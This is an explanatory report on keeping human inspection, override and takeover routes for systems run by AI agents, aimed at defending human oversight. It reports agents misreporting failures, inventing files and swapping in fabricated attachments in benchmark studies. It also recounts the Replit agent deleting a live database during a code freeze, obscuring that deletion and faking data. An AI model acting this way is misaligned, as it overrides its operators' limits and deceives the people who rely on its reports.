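# Human Override, Direct Inspection and Manual Takeover of Systems Run by AI Agents

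## What does it mean to keep direct access to a system that an agent runs?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. Some agents work in browsers, file systems and cloud accounts, and others move robots. People have direct access to a system that an agent runs day to day if they can still inspect, correct and operate it without going through the agent. A simple form of direct access has long existed in industry, where a switch on a motor panel lets a worker run a pump by hand when the automatic control fails.

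The example throughout is an imaginary company with nine employees that sells scheduling software to 1,200 dental practices. A database holds the customers' names and contracts, the software runs on rented cloud servers, and an outside payment company charges the customers' cards on the first of each month. An agent manages all of this. It adds and removes customer records, starts more servers when traffic grows, launches the monthly billing run and writes to customers whose cards fail. One employee is the operator, which here means a person responsible for a system that an agent runs. The database, the servers and the billing account are resources, the things that the agent manages.

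Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, model the agent as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At each step t, the agent selects an action a given its internal state h, its latest observation o, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The observation is always partial, because windows change while the agent is still planning and the state of some tools becomes visible only after a successful call. An agent can therefore wrongly report that billing is complete because the last page it read looked complete.

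Chen and colleagues also distinguish the action the model selects from the permission the system exercises. When the company's agent chooses to delete a duplicate customer record, the database checks whether the account that issued the command has the right to delete. The check is the same whether a model or a person wrote the command. The company gave the agent's account that right, so it can also give it to the operator's account, and it can take the agent's away.

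### Looking, correcting, taking over and handing back

Direct inspection means reading the state of a resource from the resource itself rather than from the agent's report. Suppose an agent tells its operator that it has billed all 1,200 customers. She logs in to the payment company's website with her own account and counts 1,174 charges. The agent has missed 26 customers, which she would not have learned by asking it again.

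An override is a human decision that replaces or reverses one action while the agent keeps working. For example, an agent might suspend a dental practice's account because its card has expired. The operator knows that the practice has promised a bank transfer, so she reactivates the account while the agent carries on with the other customers. The *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lets a person approve or override a decision before the system executes it, as when a driver skips the route a navigation system has generated. It also lets a person step in afterwards, through a fallback that returns the system to its earlier state.

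The second kind of override is limited because some actions cannot be reversed. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm on a mobile base and recorded successful rollback in 53.3 percent of cases. They attribute this rate partly to actions that have no reversible state. The operator can reactivate a suspended customer in a few seconds, but she cannot unsend the letter announcing the suspension.

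Manual takeover goes further than an override. People take control of the resource and keep it working while they block the agent from acting on it. On 1 November the agent starts to charge customers twice. The operator withdraws the agent's permission at the payment company, refunds the second charges, and then charges the customers the agent had not yet reached. Hand-back is the return of control to the agent. The operator restores the permission once she trusts the agent again, and the agent learns which customers she has already charged.

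*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives more formal terms for these changes of control. It defines a control point as a part of a system's interface where a controller can apply control, such as a function or a physical switch. Engagement is the process in which a controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement is the process in which a controller releases them. A transfer of control consists of both but does not include any use of the control, so an operator who holds the billing account has completed a transfer even if they have not charged anyone.

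The ISO/IEC document, however, concerns control over the AI system, which is narrower than control over the resource. It requires a controllable system to be able to show its states to a controller and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. It also describes an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, perhaps because of a communication failure or a security problem. If the company's agent enters that state, it may have lost both abilities, and the operator can do little with it. But the database and the payment account have their own control points, which still work. It therefore makes sense to define takeover by what people can do to the resource, and to treat their control over the agent separately.

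### Why approving and stopping are different from taking over

An approval step lets a person accept or reject what the agent proposes. At the company, the agent might need the operator's consent before it deletes a customer or issues a refund above 500 euros. This can prevent a good deal of harm, but it does not help her with things the agent never proposes. When the agent missed 26 customers in October, it made no request that she could refuse. Rejecting a proposal also leaves the work undone. If she rejects a faulty refund, someone still has to issue the right one.

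A stop switch, which the law requires for some AI systems, halts the agent but does not by itself let anyone run the resource. If the operator had done nothing but press stop on 1 November, after the agent had dealt with 700 customers, the double charges would have ended. But the other 500 customers would not have been billed, the people charged twice would not have been refunded, and nobody would have been adding servers when traffic grew. A stop can still be the right first move, and it is often the first step of a takeover.

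Stopping an agent is different from taking over its work, but examples from driving make the difference easy to overlook. CSIRO compares its mode switcher to a kill switch and takes its examples from driving. Safety drivers can override Waymo's automated cars, and a staff member on Baidu's automated minibus switches it to manual driving by braking. In both vehicles, someone is already sitting at working controls, so stopping the automation and taking over are nearly the same action. Nobody at the software company is sitting at the controls of the billing system on the first of the month. CSIRO says a drawback of its pattern is that performance after the switch depends heavily on the quality of the parts that don't use AI. If the company has no other way to charge the cards, billing stops when the agent is switched off.

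NIST's *Manage*, guidance from the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction. It lists superseding (bypassing) an AI system alongside disengaging and deactivating it. It also recommends that organisations regularly review their procedures for bypassing the system, including plans for redundant or backup systems that keep the business running. Organisations would not need these procedures if being able to stop the system were enough.

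### Five modes of human authority

Qin and colleagues also include approval, stopping and takeover in their framework for embodied agents, which act in the physical world through robots. They place a "runtime governance layer" between the agent and the machinery. When the agent proposes an action, the layer checks whether the agent may use that capability at all and whether the request fits the current rules. It can change the request, for example by lowering a robot arm's speed. It then monitors the execution, handles recovery and keeps a record. One of its six components is a human override interface with five authority modes.

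The last column of the table, which shows whether a person needs access that bypasses the agent, is this report's inference from what a person has to do in each mode. Qin and colleagues do not sort the modes this way.

| Mode | What the operator does at the example company | Does she need access that bypasses the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Confirms each refund before the agent issues it | No, but the gate must sit outside the agent |
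| Approval on escalation | Confirms only the refunds that a rule marks as high-risk | No, but the rule must sit outside the agent |
| Interrupt | Pauses or stops the agent at any moment | Yes, to a control that works without the agent's cooperation; no access to billing itself |
| Takeover | Charges and refunds customers herself | Yes, to read and to change the resource |
| Review only | Examines the finished billing run | Yes, to read records that the agent did not write |

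The two approval modes require the least direct access from the operator, because she acts on a proposal the agent has already made. But her approval is no safeguard if the agent can skip the approval gate. Qin and colleagues tested the gate in a simulated workspace shared with people. It blocked every risky request that lacked approval, and all such requests went ahead once the researchers removed it. This supports the claim that the gate blocks unapproved requests, but the program generated the approvals at random, so the test did not measure whether a real person would approve the right ones. The researchers leave that question to a future user study.

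Another weakness of approval on escalation is that the operator hears only about cases that something else has noticed, and so does nothing about violations that set off no alarm. In a simulation by Qin and colleagues, the framework's monitor detected 61.3 percent of the violations they injected while a task was running. That rate shouldn't be applied to real deployments, since it mostly reflects the detection probabilities they built into the simulation, which averaged 60 percent.

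Review-only authority gives a person the least power of the five, because the person acts after the event or not at all, but it still doesn't work without some direct inspection. If the only record of the October billing run is a summary that the agent wrote, the operator is reviewing the agent's account of its work. Qin and colleagues avoid this by having the governance layer keep the log. At the company, the payment company's list of charges serves the same purpose.

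Takeover is the mode that needs the most access, and Qin and colleagues did not test it. Their design also poses a problem for it, because the machinery accepts commands only from the governance layer. This protects against an agent that tries to get around the rules, but the human override interface is part of the same layer, and the layer "fails closed", which means that all actions halt if it crashes. Read strictly, the design would then shut out the person along with the agent. The researchers acknowledge that halting everything can cause failures of its own in time-critical work, and they call for redundancy and for watchdogs over the layer. The company's takeover route therefore has to bypass the agent, and it also has to bypass the agent's supervising software if it is to work when that software breaks down.

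### "In parallel": the hand-off-auto switch

Electricians solved a small version of this problem with a three-position switch called hand-off-auto. Schneider Electric's *How can manual override of an automatic control system be implemented?* gives the circuit. A motor runs when current flows through the coil of a contactor, a heavy-duty electrical switch. In the automatic version, a sensor contact, such as a thermostat or a tank's float switch, opens and closes the circuit to the coil. The manual override adds a selector switch with two contacts, each of which stays open unless someone turns the selector to it.

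The "auto" contact is in series with the sensor, one after the other on the same wire, so current flows only when both are closed. The "hand" contact is in parallel with the sensor, on a second wire that leads around it. As a logical formula:

motor runs = (auto selected AND sensor closed) OR hand selected

When a worker turns the selector to hand, the second half of the formula is true, so it no longer matters if the sensor has stuck, burnt out or been removed for repair. The second wire was there before the fault and carries current without a signal from the sensor. People's access to a resource can run in parallel with an agent's in the same way, through a route that always exists and that the agent does not grant. In the company's case, the operator has her own account at the payment company from the first day, and the agent neither issued the password nor keeps it.

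Schneider Electric's *How does a 2510FG71 operate?*, a note on one of its manual motor starters, explains that both hand and off, the middle position, override the automatic device. Off keeps the motor stopped, while hand lets it run. A worker with a flooding cellar needs the hand position, because they have to take over the motor rather than stop it.

A switch with the same three labels can instead rely on electronics to read and act on the worker's command. Schneider Electric describes a hand-off-auto switch for its TeSys Island starters that sends signals to a digital input module, in a configuration where a data network normally controls the motor. If the module or its configuration fails, the hand position may fail too. A "take control" button in an agent's own dashboard has the same weakness whenever its commands travel through the agent's platform.

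*Is your approach to Hand-Off-Auto switch use confusing workers?* (2016), an article in the trade magazine Maintenance Technology, separates the location of control from the mode of control. Location is where someone operates the device, which may be at the starter, near the motor, or at a distant controller. In automatic mode, the device follows process conditions, and in manual mode, it follows fixed input from an operator. The label "hand-off-auto" mixes location and mode. An operator who types "refund customer 318" into the agent's chat window is exercising manual control, because she made the decision, but the location of control is still the agent. If the agent is down or misreads her, the refund doesn't go through. When she enters the same refund on the payment company's website, she still makes the decision, and the refund doesn't depend on the agent.

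Turning the motor panel's selector to hand gives the worker control and also opens the auto contact, so the sensor no longer affects the motor. A second password, such as the operator's login at the payment company, doesn't shut out the agent. Until she withdraws the agent's permission, both of them can charge the same customer.

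## Why do knowledge and control gather in the agent?

The operator at the software company has had her own login at the payment company since the first day. Other companies may set things up less carefully, and even a careful one can lose the benefit within a year or two without anyone deciding to give it up, because each step toward losing it saves somebody time.

Control starts to gather in the agent when the company installs it and someone has to choose which accounts it may use. The quickest choice is to give it the administrator account for everything. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes an invented organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to "reduce friction". The organisation checks those permissions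 only once, at deployment, and other agents then come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. The scenario is about security and ends with an attacker approving payments through the agent, but the organisation had already concentrated its authority in one account before the attack.

Then the agent begins to change things. Suppose the March billing run fails for 60 practices that use the same bank, because the bank rejects too many charges at once. The agent moves those practices to a second run at night. The repair is sensible, but the agent records it only in its own memory, the notes it carries from one task to the next. On 1 April the operator logs in to the payment company and sees 60 customers without a charge. She can still charge them by hand, and she does, because she doesn't know about the second run. That night the agent charges them again.

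After a few surprises like this, it makes sense for the staff to ask the agent first. It can explain in seconds why one practice pays less than the others, so nobody opens the database. The employee who built the billing system now has little to do with it, and when she leaves for another job, the company doesn't replace her. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts a related effect called "anticipatory disinvestment". Once firms expect to automate a task, they have less reason to train people in it, and the lack of trained people then makes automation more necessary. The prediction is based on incentives rather than measurements.

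Employees may also delegate more than their employer would want. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) formalises this. Let U be the average value to the organisation of letting AI do a task unchecked, compared with doing it without AI, and let c be the effort the worker saves. The organisation benefits only if U ≥ 0, but the worker delegates whenever U ≥ −c. Suppose an employee would pay 10 euros to avoid entering a new customer by hand, and the agent's extra mistakes cost the company 4 euros per customer. Then U is −4 and c is 10, so she delegates and the company loses 4 euros. The model predicts more of this excess delegation when the AI is "jagged", meaning that its reliability varies a lot from task to task. The company also loses what the employee would have learned about the system, which the formula doesn't count.

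### Knowledge, authority and capacity

The company can lose three things in this way, and each has a different remedy. It has lost knowledge when nobody there can explain what the system does, and why, without asking the agent. It has lost authority when no person holds working credentials and permissions. It has lost capacity when it lacks the people, time or tools to do the job, even if someone knows how and has the password.

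A company can keep one of these and lack another. The operator who charged 60 customers twice had authority but lacked knowledge. The former employee may remember how billing works but no longer has a login. A company with good instructions and a working account has no capacity while the only person who can use them is on holiday.

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students as they built applications with coding agents. Of the 33 students who answered a survey afterwards, 58 percent disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague, and 55 percent disagreed that they could modify it without the agent. Half still felt responsible for its defects. The students had one week and a target of 100,000 lines of code, which encouraged them to generate more than they could read, so the percentages may not hold for a company's staff. Still,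 the results suggest that people can lose knowledge of their code quickly, since most respondents needed the agent to change it after only a week.

Loss of capacity is harder to notice, because it leaves every formal right in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps its legal authority and physical access but can hardly intervene, because it has no workable alternative to the AI. The company's owner has the right to switch the agent off at any time, but he probably won't if that means 1,200 practices go unbilled. The paper adds that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures make interrupting the AI less disruptive.

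### The San Francisco lockout

In July 2008 the city of San Francisco lost control of its computer network, although the network kept working. The fullest account is the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013), which upheld the conviction of Terry Childs, the city's principal network engineer. From 2005 Childs built and ran the network, a fibre-optic system called FiberWAN that gave city departments email, databases and internet access.

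At first, all the network engineers could read the configurations, the instructions that control the network's devices, and Childs shared the password with his assistant, Glacier Ybanez. By mid-2006 there had been many complaints about outages, and the chief operating officer, Richard Robinson, believed that undocumented changes had caused some of them. A memo reminded the engineers to track every change. Ybanez then spent many months on another assignment while Childs worked on the network alone. When Ybanez returned in the spring of 2007, the passwords had changed and the backup configurations were no longer on the shared server. Childs refused to give him access.

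Their manager, Herbert Tong, found out in May, when a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away and Ybanez could not get in to help. Tong understood the network now depended on one man. But he was under pressure to finish the network, and he feared Childs would do less work if confronted. He also believed he could fall back on the devices' password recovery feature. Before a long absence, Childs gave him a sealed envelope that supposedly contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove he had not used them, so he never learned whether they were correct.

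Childs then removed the fallback. After a power cut wiped a device at one department, Tong agreed that Childs should disable password recovery there to protect against hackers, and Childs disabled it on the equipment at every department. He kept the central devices' configurations only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. On 8 July 2008 he disabled the console ports, through which an engineer standing at the machine could have logged in.

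The next day Robinson told Childs he was moving him to other work and asked for the passwords. Childs first said he no longer had access and then gave passwords that didn't work. The city put him on leave, and police arrested him on 12 July.

The network had no outages between 9 and 21 July, and departments could keep using it. But neither the city's engineers nor the experts it hired could diagnose faults, carry out maintenance, read or change the configurations, or remove Childs as administrator. They postponed connecting two more departments. They also postponed a planned power cut at the data centre, because switching off the devices might have erased the configurations, and the city could not have been sure of starting the network again.

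The city regained access because Childs gave the passwords and backup configurations to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, on 21 July, in what CRN's *San Francisco Prosecutor Exposes City Passwords* describes as a secretly arranged jailhouse meeting. The engineers' first attempt failed, and they needed more information from Childs before they could connect through one device. The city spent $646,000 on outside consultants to evaluate the network, and its staff spent $220,000 worth of time regaining access. The trial court sentenced Childs to four years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,485,791 in restitution. According to Courthouse News Service, he accepted that he might owe $380,000 for the lockout, but the appeal judges rejected his argument that the later security spending was unrelated to his crime.

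Childs said that he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. He had a point about the meeting on 9 July, when Robinson asked him for the passwords while other people listened on a speakerphone. Three experts testified that revealing them that way was unwise. Loyola University Chicago's *Terry Childs*, a set of teaching notes, also says he had some legitimate reasons and criticises the charge as broad enough to cover much of an administrator's daily work. The city also made mistakes after the arrest. CIO's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case* reports that prosecutors put passwords for the city's remote-access service into public court papers. When the city changed those passwords, it locked out every user until they updated their settings, which was the first network failure since the arrest.

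San Francisco had money, legal ownership and plenty of skilled people, but none of these could replace a working password. A company could end up in the same position even if its agent never refused to hand over access. If the agent's platform failed while the agent held the only administrator accounts, there would be nobody to persuade. The company would still be better off than San Francisco in one respect, because Childs removed the city's fallbacks one after another, whereas the payment company can probably reset a password for an account's registered owner. The company should make sure that the registered owner is a person and that the reset message doesn't go to a mailbox the agent runs.

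### The truck factor

Software developers measure this kind of dependence by the truck factor, the smallest number of people who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before a project got into serious trouble. The administration of FiberWAN had a truck factor of one.

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated how concentrated expertise was in 1,932 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The study's program scores each developer's expertise on each file by whether they created it and their share of its changes. It then looks for the smallest group of people who are the main contributors to at least half of the files. In 57 percent of the projects that group was one person, and in another 25 percent it was two.

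All of these main developers had left in 315 projects, or 16 percent, meaning that none had contributed for at least a year. Only 128 of the 315 recovered, usually because one new person took over. Of the 27 rescuers who answered a question about what had stood in their way, seven named lack of time and five named lack of access to the main repository, where the project keeps its official code. So some people knew enough to save a project but had to wait for permission to change it.

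Researchers disagree about how much the measure predicts. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), which introduced the method, the developers of 39 percent of the systems agreed that losing the people it identified would cause trouble. Many of the others replied that someone else could take over. *Myth* (2024) rejects the idea that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities, and cites an earlier finding that those who leave have a 35 to 55 percent chance of returning. Avelino and colleagues warn against applying their results to closed-source software, and suggest that projects with financial support may behave very differently. A company can pay a replacement, which most open-source projects can't. But a stranger can study an open-source project's public code before being granted any access, which isn't possible with the software company's billing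 system.

AI agents create a further problem for the measure, because it infers understanding from authorship. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that this inference fails once an agent writes the code and a person merely accepts it. If the operator has approved all the agent's changes to the billing software under her own name, the calculation will identify her as the expert, even if she has read none of them. Wheeler offers no new data, but in Pinto and colleagues' student pairs, the partner with more recorded changes tended to feel more ownership of the code, while the study found no significant difference in how well the two partners knew it. Wheeler would measure understanding by what people can do, such as predicting how the system will respond to an unfamiliar input or finding where to make a change. The company could try this by asking the operator, before the next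 billing run, which customers the agent will charge and when.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the worry about dependence to whole societies. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. States rely on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and they argue that this gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

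If AI does the work, this second reason weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less to lose by ignoring its citizens, and people who no longer earn wages have less to bargain with. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that hand over control, which can then use their profits to push laws and public opinion toward more automation. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people could permanently lose their influence this way, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

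Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, it treats technology as the force that drives history and leaves out conflict, organised resistance and people's ability to notice what is happening and change course. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, guesses that these risks are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. It argues that handing decisions to AI that does what people want could be very good and could even increase people's effective control. It also suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge.

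Some of the original argument applies to a company of nine people. The company used to listen to the employee who built the billing system because it couldn't bill anyone without her. If she said a new discount would break the invoices, her manager waited. Once the agent does the billing, the manager can ignore the next person who raises such a concern. Competition matters too, because keeping two people able to run billing by hand costs money every month, and a rival that saves this money can charge less, at least until its agent fails.

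The claim that the loss is permanent applies less well to a single company than to a whole society, which has nobody outside it to ask for help. A company that loses control of its systems can hire people from elsewhere, go to court or ask the payment company for help. It is therefore more likely to face expense and delay than permanent loss, though a long enough delay could bankrupt it. Outside help would also become scarce if most companies had let the same skills lapse.

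Jedlička expects people to correct problems as they emerge, and San Francisco did respond. Within days of regaining access, the city had made FiberWAN a team project, and several engineers could again reach a backup of the configurations. But Tong had known about the problem for 14 months before the lockout and had put off dealing with it while the network was working. A company whose agent has billed correctly for a year will be tempted to do the same.

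### The case for depending on the agent

Every division of labour makes people depend on one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes delegation as a primary mechanism of human organisations. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on organisation theory to note that firms depend on outside providers when doing the work themselves would be slow or expensive, and that the expertise inside a firm is scattered among specialists, who can't always put it into words. If only one employee at the software company understands billing, its truck factor for billing is already one before any agent arrives. An agent that collects what the staff know and answers everyone's questions could leave the company better informed.

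Companies willingly depend on managed cloud services. In a typical managed database, the cloud provider installs updates, replaces broken disks and gives the customer no login to the underlying machine. The company loses little because it can still read and change its own customer records, and the provider's engineers understand the hidden part from looking after the same equipment for thousands of other customers. The agent's hidden knowledge is different because nobody outside the company knows why 60 practices have a separate billing run, so no support line can explain it. As with the managed database, though, the operator doesn't need direct access to every layer of the system. She needs to be able to read the list of charges and issue a refund, but she doesn't need a password to the payment company's servers.

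Agents can also document their work more thoroughly than people do. In the study by Pinto and colleagues, each part of a program needed a specification describing what it should do and how to check it. Students could write the specifications themselves or leave them to their agents, and the agents added 69 percent of them. Of the agents' specifications, 91 percent included checks, compared with 73 percent of those with no declared author. The agents' specifications were also longer, with a median of 677 words against 197. By contrast, Childs, a human expert, told his managers that no backup configurations existed when he had a copy in his backpack.

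But good documentation can go out of date or be false. The students or their agents revised only 12 percent of specifications after work on the code had begun. One team asked its agent for specifications that appeared to date from the project's first day, then replaced the project's history with a version that included them. The researchers discovered this from GitHub's activity log, which the team could not rewrite. Direct access gives the operator the same sort of check. If the agent recorded in its notes that the night run covers 60 practices, but the payment company lists 75 charges that night, she knows the notes are wrong. Direct access also lets her act on what she finds, for example by issuing a refund, which documentation alone doesn't allow. But each additional login gives someone else power over the system that they could abuse.

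Direct access can't replace the agent's speed. If charging one customer by hand takes three minutes, charging all 1,200 would take one person 60 hours, or seven and a half working days. Checking the agent's work has limits too, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* raises the question of how many agents one expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. The company can prepare for slower service, for example by deciding in advance to charge the 100 largest practices first, which would take five hours. To bill everyone on the first of the month, it would still need the agent or another program.

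## How can a person see the true state of a system without asking the agent?

The operator can't charge 1,200 customers as fast as the agent, but she can check the charges quickly because the payment company lists them all on one page. That page shows the state of the resource itself. She can also read records made by the systems the agent acts on, such as the payment company's log of which login issued each charge and when. Finally, she can read the agent's own account of its work, including its messages, summaries and notes.

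The list of charges shows what is true now, and the log shows how it came about. The agent's notes may be the only record of the reasons, such as why 60 practices have a separate night run. Problems start when people also rely on the agent's account for the current state or the history. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) call a system verifiable if people can check its success and important side effects with evidence other than the model's own account. They would compare the observed state of the system with the goal instead of asking the model whether it believes it succeeded.

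### Reports that leave out the failure

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 11 models 200 simple tasks, such as answering a question from a file. They obstructed the tasks but didn't encourage the agents to lie. Sometimes the tool for opening files returned an error, and sometimes the file didn't exist.

The researchers define a misleading report with a function Φ, which equals 1 if a task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let g be the user's goal, τ the full history of what the agent did and saw, and R its final report. The report misleads when

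Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

so the task looks complete to someone who reads only the report and incomplete to someone who reads the history.

When the file-reading tool was broken, the agents failed to report the problem in 62.5 percent of cases on average, ranging from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi K2. When a user asked for a file that didn't exist, the agents invented one and saved it in 45 percent of cases. GPT-5 scored zero on that measure because it labelled its invented files as synthetic. When the researchers told three of the models to report problems and not to guess, the rate of undisclosed failure fell from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. Guo and colleagues suspect that training favours answers that look complete, and that agents can treat an error message as a minor glitch because it reaches them as just another line of text.

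Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones do much better. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task put the agent under some kind of pressure, such as a notice from management, a threat to stop using it, a corrupted file or a limit on queries. A judging model then compared what the agent told the user with the record of what it had done. The judge found no misleading reports in 472 runs by Claude Opus 5 and few by GPT-6 Astra, but found them in 15 percent of runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and 25 percent by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

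The exact rates are uncertain, because the judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models under test. The rates also describe work under pressure, so they may overstate the problem in ordinary use. But they differ between models, so if the company's supplier replaces the model behind the agent, the operator can't assume the new reports are as reliable as the old ones.

In one of these runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clear out a mailbox. It used up its query limit without deleting anything, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *DecepEval*, another benchmark from 2026, describes an agent that had to revoke a login credential. Its tool calls failed, and it recognised that it didn't know whether the credential still worked. Under pressure from its instructions, it reported success. An operator who relied on such a report might believe she had locked out a former employee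 whose password still worked.

Inspecting the resource directly can also mislead a person if the check is superficial. Zhang and colleagues asked an agent to forward an email with a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, and sent it as the label. A person who checked only that the email had gone out with an attachment would have missed the substitution. To find it, she would have had to open the file or compare it with the original email. The benchmark's automatic scoring gave this run a higher mark for task completion than a run in which the agent admitted the problem.

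### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform creates software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, but it was only an instruction to the agent to change nothing without permission. SaaStr says that Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze, and that the app used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

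On the ninth day, the agent deleted that database. According to SaaStr, it ran some queries that returned no results and then issued destructive commands. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

In its first message about the missing data, the agent did not say that it had deleted the database. PC Gamer quotes it as telling Lemkin that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared the data since his last login. When he asked whether it had deleted the database without permission, it answered yes. The admission was correct, but the missing data was better evidence because the admission came from the same agent as the first message.

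Lemkin then asked about a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state. The agent told him this was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

The agent may have given its false answer about rollback out of ignorance rather than evasion, since SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A person could have checked Replit's public quick-start guide, which, as The Stack points out, stated that a rollback also reverses database changes. SaaStr says the false answer nearly prevented the recovery. The restore function protected Lemkin because it worked regardless of what the agent said about it.

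Much of the public evidence consists of Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, and later accounts disagree about who restored the data. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin ran the rollback himself, while an article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the deletion. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he called it "unacceptable" and said the platform had backups that users could restore with one click. Replit then separated test databases from live ones and gave the agent access to its documentation.

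Better documentation should make the agent's answers more accurate, but it doesn't show whether a particular restore will work. *Lost of database records*, a thread on a Replit forum, describes a user who lost every record and got an error message when he tried to restore them from the seven-day history. By Friday he was still waiting for support, and the history was about to expire. Lemkin couldn't have learned from a manual whether his own restore would work or fail as this one did.

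Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and false test reports. According to The Register, the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Lemkin could have counted the rows to confirm that the database contained records, but he would have had to check some of them against an outside source to learn that the people didn't exist.

### Building a view that bypasses the agent

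A company can start by giving the operator and several colleagues read-only accounts, which let them see data but not change it. They can use these accounts every day without accidentally deleting anything. The accounts should connect directly to the database, because a dashboard that the agent built may repeat the agent's mistakes. The operator needs a different login for repairs. For example, according to Replit's current documentation, members with read-only access to an app can't restore its database.

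She also needs logs that the agent can't alter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete them. They give the example of an invented update agent that can write to almost any file. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. At the software company, the database could immediately copy each new log entry to a separate store, using credentials that the agent doesn't have. The agent already can't alter the payment company's log, since it belongs to another business.

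The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against system logs. Even an intact log has gaps, because some of the agent's tools may act outside the part of the system that the company monitors. A log also records the login rather than the person or program using it, so an operator who shares a login with the agent can't use the log to tell her own changes from the agent's.

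Snapshots, which are copies of the data at one moment, help a person find changes that nobody thought to explain. A program can compare the snapshots from 31 March and 1 April and list every record that differs. It will miss a value that changed and then changed back between the two snapshots, but the log should contain both changes. Replit's snapshots hold the agent's memory and conversation as well as the database, so a person can also see what was in the agent's notes when it made a change.

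In a physical plant, a person needs a reading that doesn't depend on the agent's sensor. Suppose an agent is filling a water tank and the level sensor sticks at half full. The agent keeps pumping, and the control room screen also shows a half-full tank because it displays the same sensor's signal. A sight glass, a transparent tube on the side of the tank, shows the real level to anyone who walks up to it. A second electronic sensor lets people read the level from a distance, but it needs its own wiring and display, or one broken cable could cut off both readings.

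None of this shows what the agent will do next. For that, the company can have the agent keep its plans and memory in plain text files that staff can open, and run its recurring jobs through an ordinary scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times. On 1 April the operator would have seen the night run for 60 practices in the scheduler's list and wouldn't have charged them by hand. The list is stronger evidence than the agent's notes, because the scheduler will start whatever is on it even if the notes are out of date.

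Plans need the most caution because they are part of the agent's own account, even when a person opens the file herself, and the agent may depart from them at the first error message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

### How many records should a person check?

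Suppose the agent moves the company's 24,000 customer records to a new database and says that it moved them all correctly. The operator doesn't have time to read every record, so she picks some at random and compares each one with the old database.

If a share p of the records is wrong, a single random check lands on a correct record with probability 1 − p. The probability that n checks all land on correct records, and so miss every error, is

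(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1 percent of the records, or 240, are wrong. If the operator checks 100 records, she still has a 37 percent chance of seeing no error. If she checks 299, the chance falls to just under 5 percent. At one minute per record, checking 299 takes her about five hours.

For other values of p, she needs the smallest whole number of checks that is at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p. To detect an error rate of 0.1 percent with the same confidence, she would need 2,995 checks, which would take about 50 hours. The formula is for independent checks, but it is close enough when the list is much longer than the sample. If the list had only 1,200 records, she could detect an error rate of 1 percent by checking 264 different records.

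Finding all 299 records correct would be unlikely if 1 percent or more of all the records were wrong, but it doesn't prove that the move went well. If the operator finds even one error, she should look for its cause before she corrects it, because software tends to repeat a mistake on every similar record.

An operator checking an agent's copy of a database should draw her sample from the old database, because any record the agent failed to copy won't appear in the new one. She can also draw a smaller sample from the new database to look for records the agent invented. She should choose the records herself, after the agent has finished.

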